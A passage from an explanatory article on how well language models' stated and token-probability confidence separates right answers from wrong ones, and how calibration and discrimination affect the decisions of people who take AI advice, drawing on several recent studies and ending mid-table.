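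The two measures can produce opposite rankings. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher area than Mistral on the second (0.80 versus 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 versus 0.77). Mistral had less information to convey but conveyed a larger share of it.

Skill explains only part of the drop in area. GPT-5's meta-d' on the second task was 2.0. An ideal observer with that d' who could report every degree of certainty would have an area of about 0.80, but GPT-5 had 0.73. Mistral's meta-d' of 0.86 on the third task corresponds to an area of about 0.64, but Mistral had 0.55. On the first task, where the models used the full rating scale, GPT-5's area of 0.87 is almost exactly what its meta-d' implies. On the other tasks the models used fewer of the five points, and Mistral used essentially two, which created ties that lowered the area. Fitting meta-d' accounts for a coarse scale, so the ratio can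 be respectable even when the ratings give a user very little information.

### Open questions and a corrected result

Most questions people ask a chatbot have more than two possible answers, and meta-d' does not apply to them. Cacioli explains that a question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no two states of the world to tell apart and no yes-or-no response, so there is no type 1 d' to divide by. A researcher can still compute the ratio by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two states, but then d' and meta-d' both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and the ratio is near 1 whatever the model. When Cacioli tried this, the ratios mostly reproduced the slopes of the models' z-ROC lines.

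He replaced the ratio with a measure adapted from the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. If an advisor is right with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For advisor C, who is right 80% of the time, H is 0.722 bits. It is 0.286 among C's 60 recommendations at 95% and 0.984 among the 40 at 57.5%, for a weighted average of 0.565. C's confidence therefore removes 0.157 bits, or 22% of the uncertainty. The figure is also 22% for D, but 0% for A and 100% for B. With limited data, even meaningless confidence appears to remove some uncertainty, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracted the average result.

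The measure does not require normal curves and works with any number of possible answers, but it still depends on skill. For the ideal observers in the first table, confidence removes about 6% of the uncertainty when d' is 1 and 19% when d' is 2, although both observers use all their evidence. Dividing by H(p) adjusts for how often an advisor is right but not for how much evidence it had, which nobody knows for an open question. Cacioli calls the result metacognitive efficiency, but it is closer to a measure of discrimination, and in his data it ranked the four models in the same order as the type 2 AUC did.

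Those data are the 224,000 answers that the four models gave at different temperatures. An earlier version of the study reported that, in the trivia results, the less accurate a model was, the more its confidence revealed about its mistakes. Cacioli withdrew the claim in July 2026 because the automatic marker had made errors on long-winded answers, which hurt Mistral, the wordiest model, most. The new marker accepts any answer that contains the words of a known right answer consecutively.

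| Model | Right, old → new marking | Uncertainty removed, old → new marking |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 42.7% → 56.0% | 32.8% → 20.6% |
| Llama 3, base | 42.8% → 47.8% | 29.2% → 30.0% |
| Llama 3, instruction-trained | 54.3% → 58.4% | 27.6% → 26.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 60.0% → 62.7% | 14.3% → 15.1% |

With the old marks, ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by information. With the new marks, the rank correlation between accuracy and information is −0.80 on trivia and 0 on the second set of questions. Even −0.80 is weak evidence with four models, since one in six random orderings would give a correlation at least that negative.

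The new marks may also change, because people judged 18.4% of the answers the repaired marker still rejects to be right, and this share varies between models by a factor of 2.4. With the new marks, Mistral's confidence removes less uncertainty than Gemma 2's on the second set of questions (8.5% against 10.8%). Cacioli still describes Gemma 2 as the least informative model on both sets, which was true with the old marks.

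### When efficiency matters

Someone choosing an advisor for a particular job can ignore efficiency. On the missing "the" task, GPT-5's area was 0.77 and the other models' were about 0.56. A user who wants to know which answers to check benefits from that difference whether it comes from GPT-5's greater skill or its better self-knowledge. Accuracy and raw discrimination describe what the user will experience, provided they are measured on the user's own kind of case.

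Developers do need to know a model's efficiency, so they can see where it has room to improve. On the spoken-or-written task, DeepSeek had an area of 0.63, but an ideal observer with the same d' of 2.52 would reach 0.86. Better confidence reports could close much of that gap even if the model got no better at judging sentences. On the missing "the" task, Mistral's d' of 1.24 limits its area to about 0.70 unless it gets better at the task.

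Efficiency could also help a buyer who has test results only for easier or harder work than their own. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 on all three tasks, so a buyer could roughly forecast its meta-d' from d' alone. The same forecast would have failed for Mistral, whose ratio ranged from 0.69 to 0.90.

### How models score when they state a percentage

Most users cannot see a model's internal probabilities, so they ask it how sure it is. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models how sure they were after each of about 3,100 questions on academic subjects, school arithmetic and common misconceptions. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest available in early 2026 and have since had successors.

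| Model | Right | ECE | Reported AUC | Commonest confidence | Share of answers on three commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.08 | 0.88 | 95 | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76% | 0.11 | 0.84 | 90 | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 0.13 | 0.82 | 95 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 72% | 0.13 | 0.80 | 90 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 0.15 | 0.79 | 100 | 92% |
| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 0.17 | 0.74 | 100 | 90% |

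The models could choose from 101 confidence values and used between 15 and 28 of them. The values they used most often were too high. When GPT-5.2 gave 95%, it was right 85% of the time, and when Gemini gave 100%, it was right 79% of the time.

At least two of the areas in the table cannot be correct if the other figures are. Gemini stated 100% confidence on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those, barely more than its 78% overall. About 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones are therefore tied at the top rating. Even if Gemini ranked all its remaining answers perfectly, these ties would limit its area to about 0.6, well below the reported 0.79. Qwen3-30B's figures conflict in the same way, though by less. The calibration results are consistent, since Gemini's overconfidence at 100% accounts for nearly all of its ECE. The study is good evidence that models' confidence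 ratings cluster at a few inflated values, but weak evidence about how well those ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

The replies still crowd together when the scale changes. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were still multiples of five. On a scale from 60 ("no confidence") to 100, the models' replies stayed close to the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, 18% of Gemini's replies fell clearly outside the permitted range.

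Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which every model had a higher meta-d' ratio and a lower ECE. The ratios depend on the forced method that Cacioli rejects, and the improvement in ECE depends largely on how the answers are binned. On the academic questions, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that each held the same number of answers. Llama 4 Maverick's fell by 0.033 with equal-width bins and by 0.003 with equal-count bins. These results give little reason to expect a shorter scale to help, though it may do no harm.

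When a model rates nearly all its answers as high confidence, the ratings can give a user little help in spotting the wrong ones. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3 answered 237 exam questions and rated their confidence. All three gave a rating of 8 or more to about 98% of their answers, including about 94% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o's high ratings were significantly more common among its right answers, but a nurse who distrusted every answer rated below 8 would have caught only 4 of its 71 mistakes. The type 2 AUC at that single cut-off is 0.53, though the differences between ratings of 8, 9 and 10 might have given the nurse more information.

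### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A language model produces text in small units called tokens and calculates a probability for each token it could write next. When a developer makes these probabilities available, they are a second, often better, measure of the model's confidence.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares stated confidence with token probabilities in older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, on 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models' stated confidence was almost always above 80%, whether they were right or wrong, with medians from 90% to 100%. The probabilities of their answer tokens were also high, with medians from 93% to 100%, so neither measure could be read as the chance that an answer was right. But the token probabilities varied more, and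 in every model they exceeded 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones. When a model was wrong, it often spread its probability over several options.

The advantage depends on the task. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, token probabilities discriminated far better than stated confidence on document questions, but both were close to chance on mathematics.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the token probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less well afterwards. Post-training is the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Relabelling can often repair this kind of loss in calibration, but the result does not show whether post-training also harms discrimination.

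Cacioli's study allows a small test of that question because it includes Llama 3 with and without instruction training. On trivia, the AUC was 0.833 with the training and 0.847 without it. On the second set of questions, confidence removed slightly more uncertainty in the trained version (15.7% against 14.5%). Instruction training made this model more accurate on trivia but barely changed its discrimination.

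The post-training OpenAI used on GPT-4 damaged its calibration, but later methods can improve calibration. Damani and colleagues' model became much better calibrated when they added a Brier score to its reward.

### Before and after a task

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared chatbots with people in five studies between late 2023 and March 2025. In three of them, both groups estimated how many questions they would get right, did the task without feedback, and then estimated how many they had got right. One task was a 22-question quiz, with questions such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. Each chatbot took the quiz 100 times.

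| | Right, out of 22 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Type 2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |

Gemini became more overconfident after both the quiz and a drawing game. In the game, it recognised fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, but its estimate of its score rose from 10 beforehand to 14 afterwards. ChatGPT-4 recognised 12.5, and its estimate rose from 13.2 to 16.1.

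Both people and some chatbots sometimes estimated their scores more accurately after the task than before. Haiku did so in both of the studies that included it, and Sonnet in one of the two. People improved clearly in the drawing game and marginally in a quiz about an unnamed university. They did not improve in the quiz shown above, where their first estimate was about right on average and their second was lower than the score they could expect from guessing. These results are more mixed than Bittel's account in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a news story from the researchers' university, which reported that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations.

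Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of doing a task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots lack this information. They acknowledge that Haiku's results don't fit this explanation well. They also caution that 100 runs of one chatbot are less independent than the answers of 100 people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

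An estimate of one's total score does not show which answers are wrong, and the chatbots that were good at estimating their scores or at identifying their errors were not always good at both. Gemini overestimated its quiz score more than any other chatbot, yet its confidence discriminated between right and wrong answers better than ChatGPT's or Haiku's. Before the quiz about the university, a newer version of Sonnet predicted its score out of 30 with an average error of 1.1, compared with 4.8 for the people. But its type 2 AUC on the same questions was 0.52, no better than the people's.

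## What discrimination and calibration are each worth to the person advised

Suppose the person taking advice has a 70% chance of being right in every case when deciding alone. They then do best to follow the advisor only when its recommendation has more than a 70% chance of being right. The table shows how many of 100 decisions are right with each of the four imaginary advisors, each of which is right on 80 of its 100 recommendations.

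| Advisor | User takes the percentages at their word | User knows how often each label is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 94 |
| C | 85 | 85 |
| D | 80 | 85 |

With C, the user accepts the 60 recommendations at 95%, of which 57 are right, and decides the other 40 alone, getting 28 right. A user who knows B's record accepts its 80 right recommendations and decides the other 20 cases alone, getting 14 right. If there are only two possible answers, this user can instead reverse B's wrong recommendations and get all 100 right. D ranks its cases as well as C does, but if the user believes its 85% label, they accept every recommendation and do no better than with A.

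Discrimination sets how much a user can gain. Calibration decides whether they gain it, unless they already know how the labels mislead.

### Whom miscalibration hurts

D's labels lose this user five right decisions, but do many other users no harm. Someone who is right 50% of the time alone should follow D on every case, and will. Someone who is right 90% of the time should follow D only on the cases labelled 99%, and will, because 85% is below their own accuracy. A wrong label does harm only when the user's accuracy lies between the labelled accuracy and D's true accuracy on those cases. D's labels therefore harm only users who are right between 57.5% and 85% of the time, or between 95% and 99%.

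The average harm over all users has a simple form. Let a user be right with probability u and follow the advisor when its stated confidence q is higher than u. Compare this user with someone who always knows whether a recommendation is right. Rejecting a right recommendation costs the user 1 − u on average, and accepting a wrong one costs u. If every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally common, the average losses are

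right recommendation: ∫ (1 − u) du from q to 1 = ½(1 − q)²

wrong recommendation: ∫ u du from 0 to q = ½q²

The average loss is therefore half the Brier score. That score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, so across this whole population, an improvement in calibration (lower reliability) helps as much as an equal improvement in discrimination (higher resolution). D's reliability of 0.031 leads to about 1.6 fewer right decisions in every hundred, and C's resolution of 0.034 leads to about 1.7 more than with A. The effects can be very different for an individual user. For example, someone who is right 90% of the time makes three more right decisions in a hundred because of C's discrimination, and loses none because of D's miscalibration.

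A single figure for discrimination also can't determine which advisor will help a given user more. Suppose E gives 200 recommendations at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, while F gives 100 at 100% and 200 at 70%. Both are perfectly calibrated and 80% accurate, with a resolution of 0.02 and a type 2 AUC of 0.71. Suppose also that users follow a recommendation only when its confidence is higher than their own accuracy. A user who is right 65% of the time alone then gets 245 of the 300 decisions right with E and 240 with F. A user who is right 85% of the time alone gets 265 right with E and 270 with F.

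*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that judgements with equal resolution can support opposite decisions at different thresholds, so it uses a stricter test named after the statistician David Blackwell. Under this test, one set of calibrated probabilities is at least as good as another for every decision-maker if it has the same average and spreads the other set's values further apart. C passes against A because it splits A's single group into a better and a worse one. Neither E nor F passes against the other.

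### Li and Steyvers's model

Li and Steyvers extend this reasoning to confidence on a continuous scale. Their advisor is right with probability θ. As in their formula for the type 2 AUC, the log odds of its confidence are normally distributed among right recommendations and among wrong ones, with the same standard deviation σ but means d standard deviations apart. The user is right with probability u on every case, and knows both u and how often the advisor is right at each level of confidence.

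Write logit(p) for the log odds of p, x for the log odds of the stated confidence and m for the midpoint between the two centres. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that the recommendation is right are

logit(θ) + (d/σ)(x − m)

The user should switch from their own answer to the advisor's where this equals logit(u). Solving for x gives the switch-point:

x* = m + σ[logit(u) − logit(θ)]/d

A more capable user has a higher switch-point, and a more accurate advisor lowers it. The share of the advisor's right recommendations that fall below the switch-point is Φ(r), and the share of its wrong ones is Φ(r + d), where

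r = [logit(u) − logit(θ)]/d − d/2

The accuracy of the final decisions is then

u[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

The term in square brackets after u is the share of cases the user decides alone, and the user gets a proportion u of these right. The last term is the share of cases in which the user accepts a correct recommendation.

If a user is right 55% of the time and the advisor has an accuracy of 0.66 and an AUC of 0.76, then d is about 1 and r is about −0.96. The user rejects 17% of the right recommendations and 51% of the wrong ones, and so decides 29% of all cases alone. The final accuracy is 0.55 × 0.29 + 0.66 × 0.83, or about 0.71.

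Neither m nor σ appears in the final formula. Shifting or stretching all of an advisor's log odds would ruin its calibration, but this user would only have to move the switch-point. The formula has no term for calibration because Li and Steyvers assume that the user already knows what they would otherwise need calibration to learn.

### The dot-colour experiment

Li and Steyvers tested these predictions on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of dots in four colours. One colour had 150 dots and each of the others had 100. People judged which colour was most common and rated their confidence, then saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence and could revise their own. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials. Each person worked with one of five assistants, whose accuracy and AUC the experimenters had set. The predictions in the table are for a user who is right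 55% of the time, the participants' average before seeing advice.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

With the assistant's accuracy fixed at 0.66, better discrimination raised people's final accuracy by 11 points, compared with a predicted 16. The assistant with an accuracy of 0.55 helped people significantly more than the three more accurate ones with lower AUCs, and it tied with a more accurate assistant that had the same AUC. Accuracy may still have mattered in that tie. Given each group's own starting accuracy, the formula predicts a gap of only 3 or 4 points between the two groups, which a comparison with just over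 20 people per group could easily miss.

The predictions also understate what an ideal user could do, because they treat every animation as equally hard for the user. A user who is right on 80% of the easy half of the animations and 30% of the hard half averages 55%. This user would reach 73% by accepting advice only on the hard half, even from the first assistant, whose confidence carries no information. Li and Steyvers have a second version of the model in which the user's confidence varies with the difficulty of the animation.

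In a separate analysis in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers used a statistical rule to choose between the answers of people and image classifiers that had labelled the same distorted photographs. Across 4,000 pairings of a person with a classifier, predicted accuracy correlated with actual accuracy at 0.92. But the classifier's AUC had only about half the predicted effect (a regression coefficient of 0.07 instead of 0.15). Because the rule made the choices, people misjudging the advice cannot explain the shortfall.

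### When the less accurate advisor is the better one

An advisor with perfect discrimination shows the user exactly which of its recommendations to reject. The user accepts the right ones and answers the rest alone, for a final accuracy of θ + (1 − θ)u, where θ is the advisor's accuracy and u is the user's own. With an advisor that has no discrimination, the user can do no better than the larger of θ and u. A perfectly discriminating advisor that is right 55% of the time therefore beats an undiscriminating one that is right 66% of the time for any user who is right more than about 24% of the time alone, since 0.55 + 0.45u then exceeds 0.66.

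The comparison is closer when both advisors discriminate to some degree. These are the formula's results for two of the assistants from the experiment.

| User alone | With accuracy 0.55, AUC 0.99 | With accuracy 0.66, AUC 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56.5% | 66.1% |
| 25% | 64.2% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 70.6% | 71.4% |
| 55% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| 70% | 84.3% | 81.4% |

The less accurate advisor becomes the better one when the user's own accuracy, u, reaches about 45%. It makes more mistakes but marks nearly all of them, so the user can reject those recommendations and answer the questions alone. If u is 0, rejecting a recommendation never helps. The user then accepts everything, and the final accuracy equals the advisor's accuracy, θ, whatever the AUC, so the more accurate advisor is better.

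Li and Steyvers describe this as a user performing at chance, and their example has a user who is right 1% of the time. That figure suits open questions but not multiple choice. In the dot task, someone who hadn't seen the dots but knew that the assistant's colour was wrong could guess among the other three and be right a third of the time. With a perfectly discriminating assistant that is right 55% of the time, this person would be right 70% of the time, which is better than accepting every answer from an assistant that is right 66% of the time.

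Discrimination is also worth little when the advisor is much more accurate than the user. If an advisor is right 95% of the time and has an AUC of 0.90, a user who is right 55% of the time reaches 95.4% accuracy, less than half a percentage point better than accepting all the advice. The same confidence is worth far more if the user can send doubtful cases to a specialist who is also right 95% of the time. Final accuracy then rises to 98%, and the specialist sees only 21% of the cases. Li and Steyvers suggest such arrangements, including a small language model that passes doubtful questions to a larger, more expensive one.

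### The case for judging AI by its discrimination

Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue that an AI system should report how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and that this will be key to knowing when to trust it. They observe that people tend to trust an AI more when it sounds confident, even if it is no more accurate.

Lee and colleagues rely mainly on studies of pairs of people. In an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, two people judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast, and talked it over when they disagreed. The results fitted a model in which partners share their confidence and give more weight to the surer one. Working together helped when the partners were about equally good at the task, but when one was much weaker, the joint decisions were worse than the better partner's own. Pescetelli and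 colleagues later found that pairs gained more from working together when their confidence discriminated better between correct and incorrect judgments. Lee and colleagues conclude that confidence has to track who is right for sharing it to help.

The dot experiment supports Lee and colleagues on the value of discrimination. It is weaker evidence for the value of reporting discrimination to users, because participants learned about their assistant from 100 rounds of feedback. Users also can't tell from an AUC when to switch to the AI's answer. C and D have the same AUC, but a user who is right 70% of the time should accept answers with C's lower label only if that label exceeds 70%, and should reject answers with D's lower label even though it reads 85%. Lee and colleagues propose showing sensitivity on a thermometer-like scale, or giving users five to ten minutes of practice with one AI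 that discriminates well and one that doesn't. Practice with the system the user will have seems more promising, since it could also teach them what that system's labels mean. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether reporting sensitivity helps more than reporting percentage correct.

Discrimination is also usually worth less in practice than the assistants with an AUC of 0.99 suggest. GPT-5's highest AUC in the sentence tasks was 0.87. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people's confidence in their own test answers had average AUCs between 0.70 and 0.75. For the user with 55% accuracy and an advisor with 66%, the formula gives a gain of about seven percentage points from raising the AUC from 0.65 to 0.85. Raising the advisor's accuracy to about 74% would produce the same gain.

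Buyers may rarely have to choose between accuracy and discrimination. Li and Steyvers measured both in 102 versions of open language models on a reading-comprehension test and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC. Among image classifiers, the correlation was 0.90. The more accurate model usually discriminated better too, although there were exceptions, such as three versions of Llama with low accuracy and high AUCs.

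All these gains assume an ideal user, and Li and Steyvers acknowledge that their formula gives an upper bound. Real users can fall far below it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people told that an AI was about 76% accurate answered correctly only 49.8% of the time after seeing its predictions.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

The model counts every mistake equally, and Li and Steyvers leave unequal costs to later work. In medicine, missing a cancer is usually worse than operating on a benign tumour. Let F be the cost of acting needlessly, M the cost of failing to act when action was needed, and p the probability that it is needed. Acting costs (1 − p)F on average and not acting costs pM, so the user should act when

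p > F/(F + M)

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) derives the same cut-off in more general notation. By this formula, the usual 10% threshold for ADNEX implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as needless extensive surgery.

Calibration matters most near this cut-off. Suppose a model gives 100 women a 5% probability of cancer when 15 of them have it. The doctor doesn't choose the extensive operation, and the 15 missed cancers do as much harm as 135 needless operations. Operating on all 100 women would have led to only 85 needless operations. Suppose the model gives another 100 women a 99% probability when 80 of them have cancer. The doctor operates, which is also the right choice at 80%. The gap in expected calibration error is 10 points for the first group and 19 for the second, although only the first gap did any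 harm.

When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the user may also need to respond differently to recommendations made with the same confidence. An advisor that says "malignant" with 85% confidence and one that says "benign" with 85% confidence are equally likely to be right. But if the cut-off for operating is a 10% chance of cancer, the doctor should follow the first recommendation and override the second, which still leaves a 15% chance of cancer. A type 2 AUC treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so it can't guide this decision. The doctor needs a probability of cancer that is accurate around 10%, and enough discrimination to put most patients clearly above or below that cut-off.

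### When advisor and user find the same cases hard

The 85 right decisions with advisor C depended on the user being right 70% of the time whether or not C was sure. If the user is instead right on 80% of the cases where C is sure and 55% of those where it isn't, the user's overall accuracy is still 70%, but C's answers in its weaker group, at 57.5%, are now slightly better than the user's own. The user does best by always following C, which gets 80 right, the same as with A, so C's discrimination is worth nothing to this user. If the user is right on 60% of C's sure cases and 85% of its unsure ones, following C only when it is sure gets 91 right. C's AUC is the same for all these users.

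This may be why the AUC mattered less than predicted for the image classifiers. The photographs had different amounts of distortion, and a badly distorted one is likely to be hard for both a person and a classifier.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a fixed rule for turning several parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no can do worse than the least accurate party alone, unless it practically always defers to the same party. Following whoever is more confident is one rule that can fail this way.

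For example, suppose a user is always 70% confident, and an advisor is 80% confident on half the cases and 60% confident on the other half. Both are calibrated and right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, following whoever is more confident gives 75% accuracy. But if the user is right on 90% of the cases where the advisor is 80% confident and 50% of the rest, the more confident party is the less accurate one on both halves, and following them gives only 65% accuracy.

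The theorem's one exception is that it is safe to defer to a calibrated party that is completely certain. Peng and colleagues conclude that in all other cases a guarantee requires either independent predictions or data on how the two parties' predictions and the outcomes vary together, so the separate calibration records of a doctor and an AI are not enough.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reach a similar view by counting corrections. A person and an AI do better together than either does alone only if each can catch enough of the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they found that a large advantage for the AI could prevent this by discouraging people from correcting it. Even when people relied too much on the AI, the pair could still be more accurate than either alone, provided their mistakes differed enough.

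### Confidence that fits the user's own

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez studied users who combine an advisor's confidence with their own sensibly, meaning that raising either confidence never makes them less willing to act. They proved that in some cases every sensible policy falls short of the best one, even though the advisor is perfectly calibrated and, on average, acting is more likely to be right when the user is more confident.

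A doctor choosing whom to treat might face the following 300 patients.

| AI's probability that treatment helps | Doctor's own view | Patients | Treatment helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | doubtful | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| 40% | hopeful | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| 90% | hopeful | 200 | 180 (90%) |

The AI is calibrated, since treatment helps 40 of the 100 patients at 40% and 180 of the 200 at 90%. The doctor's view is also informative, because treatment helps 74% of the patients the doctor is hopeful about and 70% of those the doctor doubts. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy at 40% is to treat only the patients the doctor doubts, which gives 256 right decisions out of 300. No sensible doctor would do this, and the best sensible policy, treating only the patients at 90%, gives 240.

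Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence aligned with the user's if the chance of the outcome never falls when both confidences rise or stay the same. Under perfect alignment, some sensible policy is the best one. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and violations are no larger than α, their theorem guarantees a sensible policy within 2.5α of the best. This guarantee is loose, since with violations of 10 percentage points, that policy could still be right 25 percentage points less often than the best one.

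One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the AI would first ask for the doctor's view, then say 70% for patients the doctor is doubtful about and 20% for those the doctor is hopeful about. This calibrates the AI within subgroups that the user can recognize. It also improves discrimination, because the AI's figure now contains information from the doctor.

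To see whether alignment matters in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 judgements by 471 people on art periods, sarcasm, incomes and photographs of cities. In all four tasks, people separated the two possible answers better after seeing an AI's confidence. They did better than the AI alone only in the city task, where alignment was best. One success in four tasks is weak evidence, and tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, as the paper acknowledges.

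*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was calibrated by design. In one group, the researchers broke alignment by showing players too many red cards when the pile held fewer reds than the AI's estimate implied, and too few when it held more. In a second group, they did not bias the selection of cards, and in a third, they biased it the opposite way.

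Players who started with the wrong colour ended with the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two aligned groups than in the misaligned group. Yet the misaligned AI had the lowest measured calibration error, at 0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090 for the aligned ones.

But misalignment may not have caused most of that gap. The rigged cards pulled players towards the AI's figure, so mistaken players often agreed with the AI and had no reason to correct themselves. The best accuracy any sensible policy could reach also barely differed between the groups, so the theorem explains little of the gap. A fourth group provides a cleaner test. Its players saw cards rigged in the same way as the misaligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI separately for each level of player confidence, using data from 302 other people. This raised the share of best final guesses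 by about 2 percentage points. The evidence of improvement was strong for players who started with the right colour and weak for those who started with the wrong one.

Alignment may also help users learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that a learner can find the best policy more efficiently when the two confidences are perfectly aligned. In data from two studies with people, alignment was only approximate, but assuming it was perfect could still make learning more efficient.

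Users also need different things from an advisor's confidence depending on whether they will still have the advisor later. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with a neural network that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the network's answers.

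All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The reliability part of its Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The novices were right about 70% of the time, so the overcautious probabilities suited their ability better than the network's true level of certainty did.

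## How people read and judge an advisor's confidence

The users in the previous calculations either accepted an advisor's percentages as stated or knew exactly how often each label was right. Real people have to form an opinion of the advisor first. They might value good discrimination or good calibration, or they might just trust whoever sounds most confident.

### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to judge two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), both advisors made the same 24 predictions and got the same 18 right, but one was always 15 points more confident. If the moderate advisor gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the extreme advisor gave it 80%. Adding 15 points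 to every figure leaves the cases in the same order, so the advisors discriminated equally well, but the moderate advisor was better calibrated.

In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. They also thought this advisor knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct predictions. Price and Stone explain this with a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident advisor is more knowledgeable and more often right.

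Sah and colleagues suspect that the students paid little attention to accuracy because they made no predictions of their own and apparently earned nothing for choosing well. That may be part of the explanation, but the third experiment suggested that students who enjoy effortful thinking liked the overconfident advisor more.

The students may also have judged each forecast by its distance from the result, which is easy to do by eye but is not a proper score. The extreme advisor's forecast was closer to the result on 18 stocks and further away on 6. If the moderate advisor always said 75% and the extreme one 90%, the average distance would be 0.375 for the moderate advisor and 0.30 for the extreme one, so the extreme advisor would look better. The Brier score, which is the average squared distance, would favor the moderate advisor, at 0.19 compared with 0.21.

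### When confident mistakes backfire

The rival view, the calibration hypothesis, holds that unjustified confidence makes an advisor less credible once people find out about it. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested it with court testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) summarizes the two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to doubts, and in half the versions the witness put a thief's departure an hour and a half too early. Students found the sure witness more credible than the doubtful one when there was no error, but less credible when there was one.

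In the other experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the hesitant witness more credible. The error had nothing to do with the accident, so people seem to have judged how much to trust each witness's confidence in general.

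Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know*, reconcile the two views. People presume that confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about a particular person.

Sah and colleagues examined how easy it has to be to get that evidence. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten people from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each guess they saw an advisor's estimate and could revise their own. For the first five photographs, the advisor also gave a confidence level, and people then learned the true weight. Each person had one of four fictional advisors, who was either right or wrong about all five of these photographs and had an average confidence of either 95% or 30%. The second study used only five photographs and gave some people the same free feedback. The table shows average credibility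 ratings.

| Advisor | First study | Second study, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 95% confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
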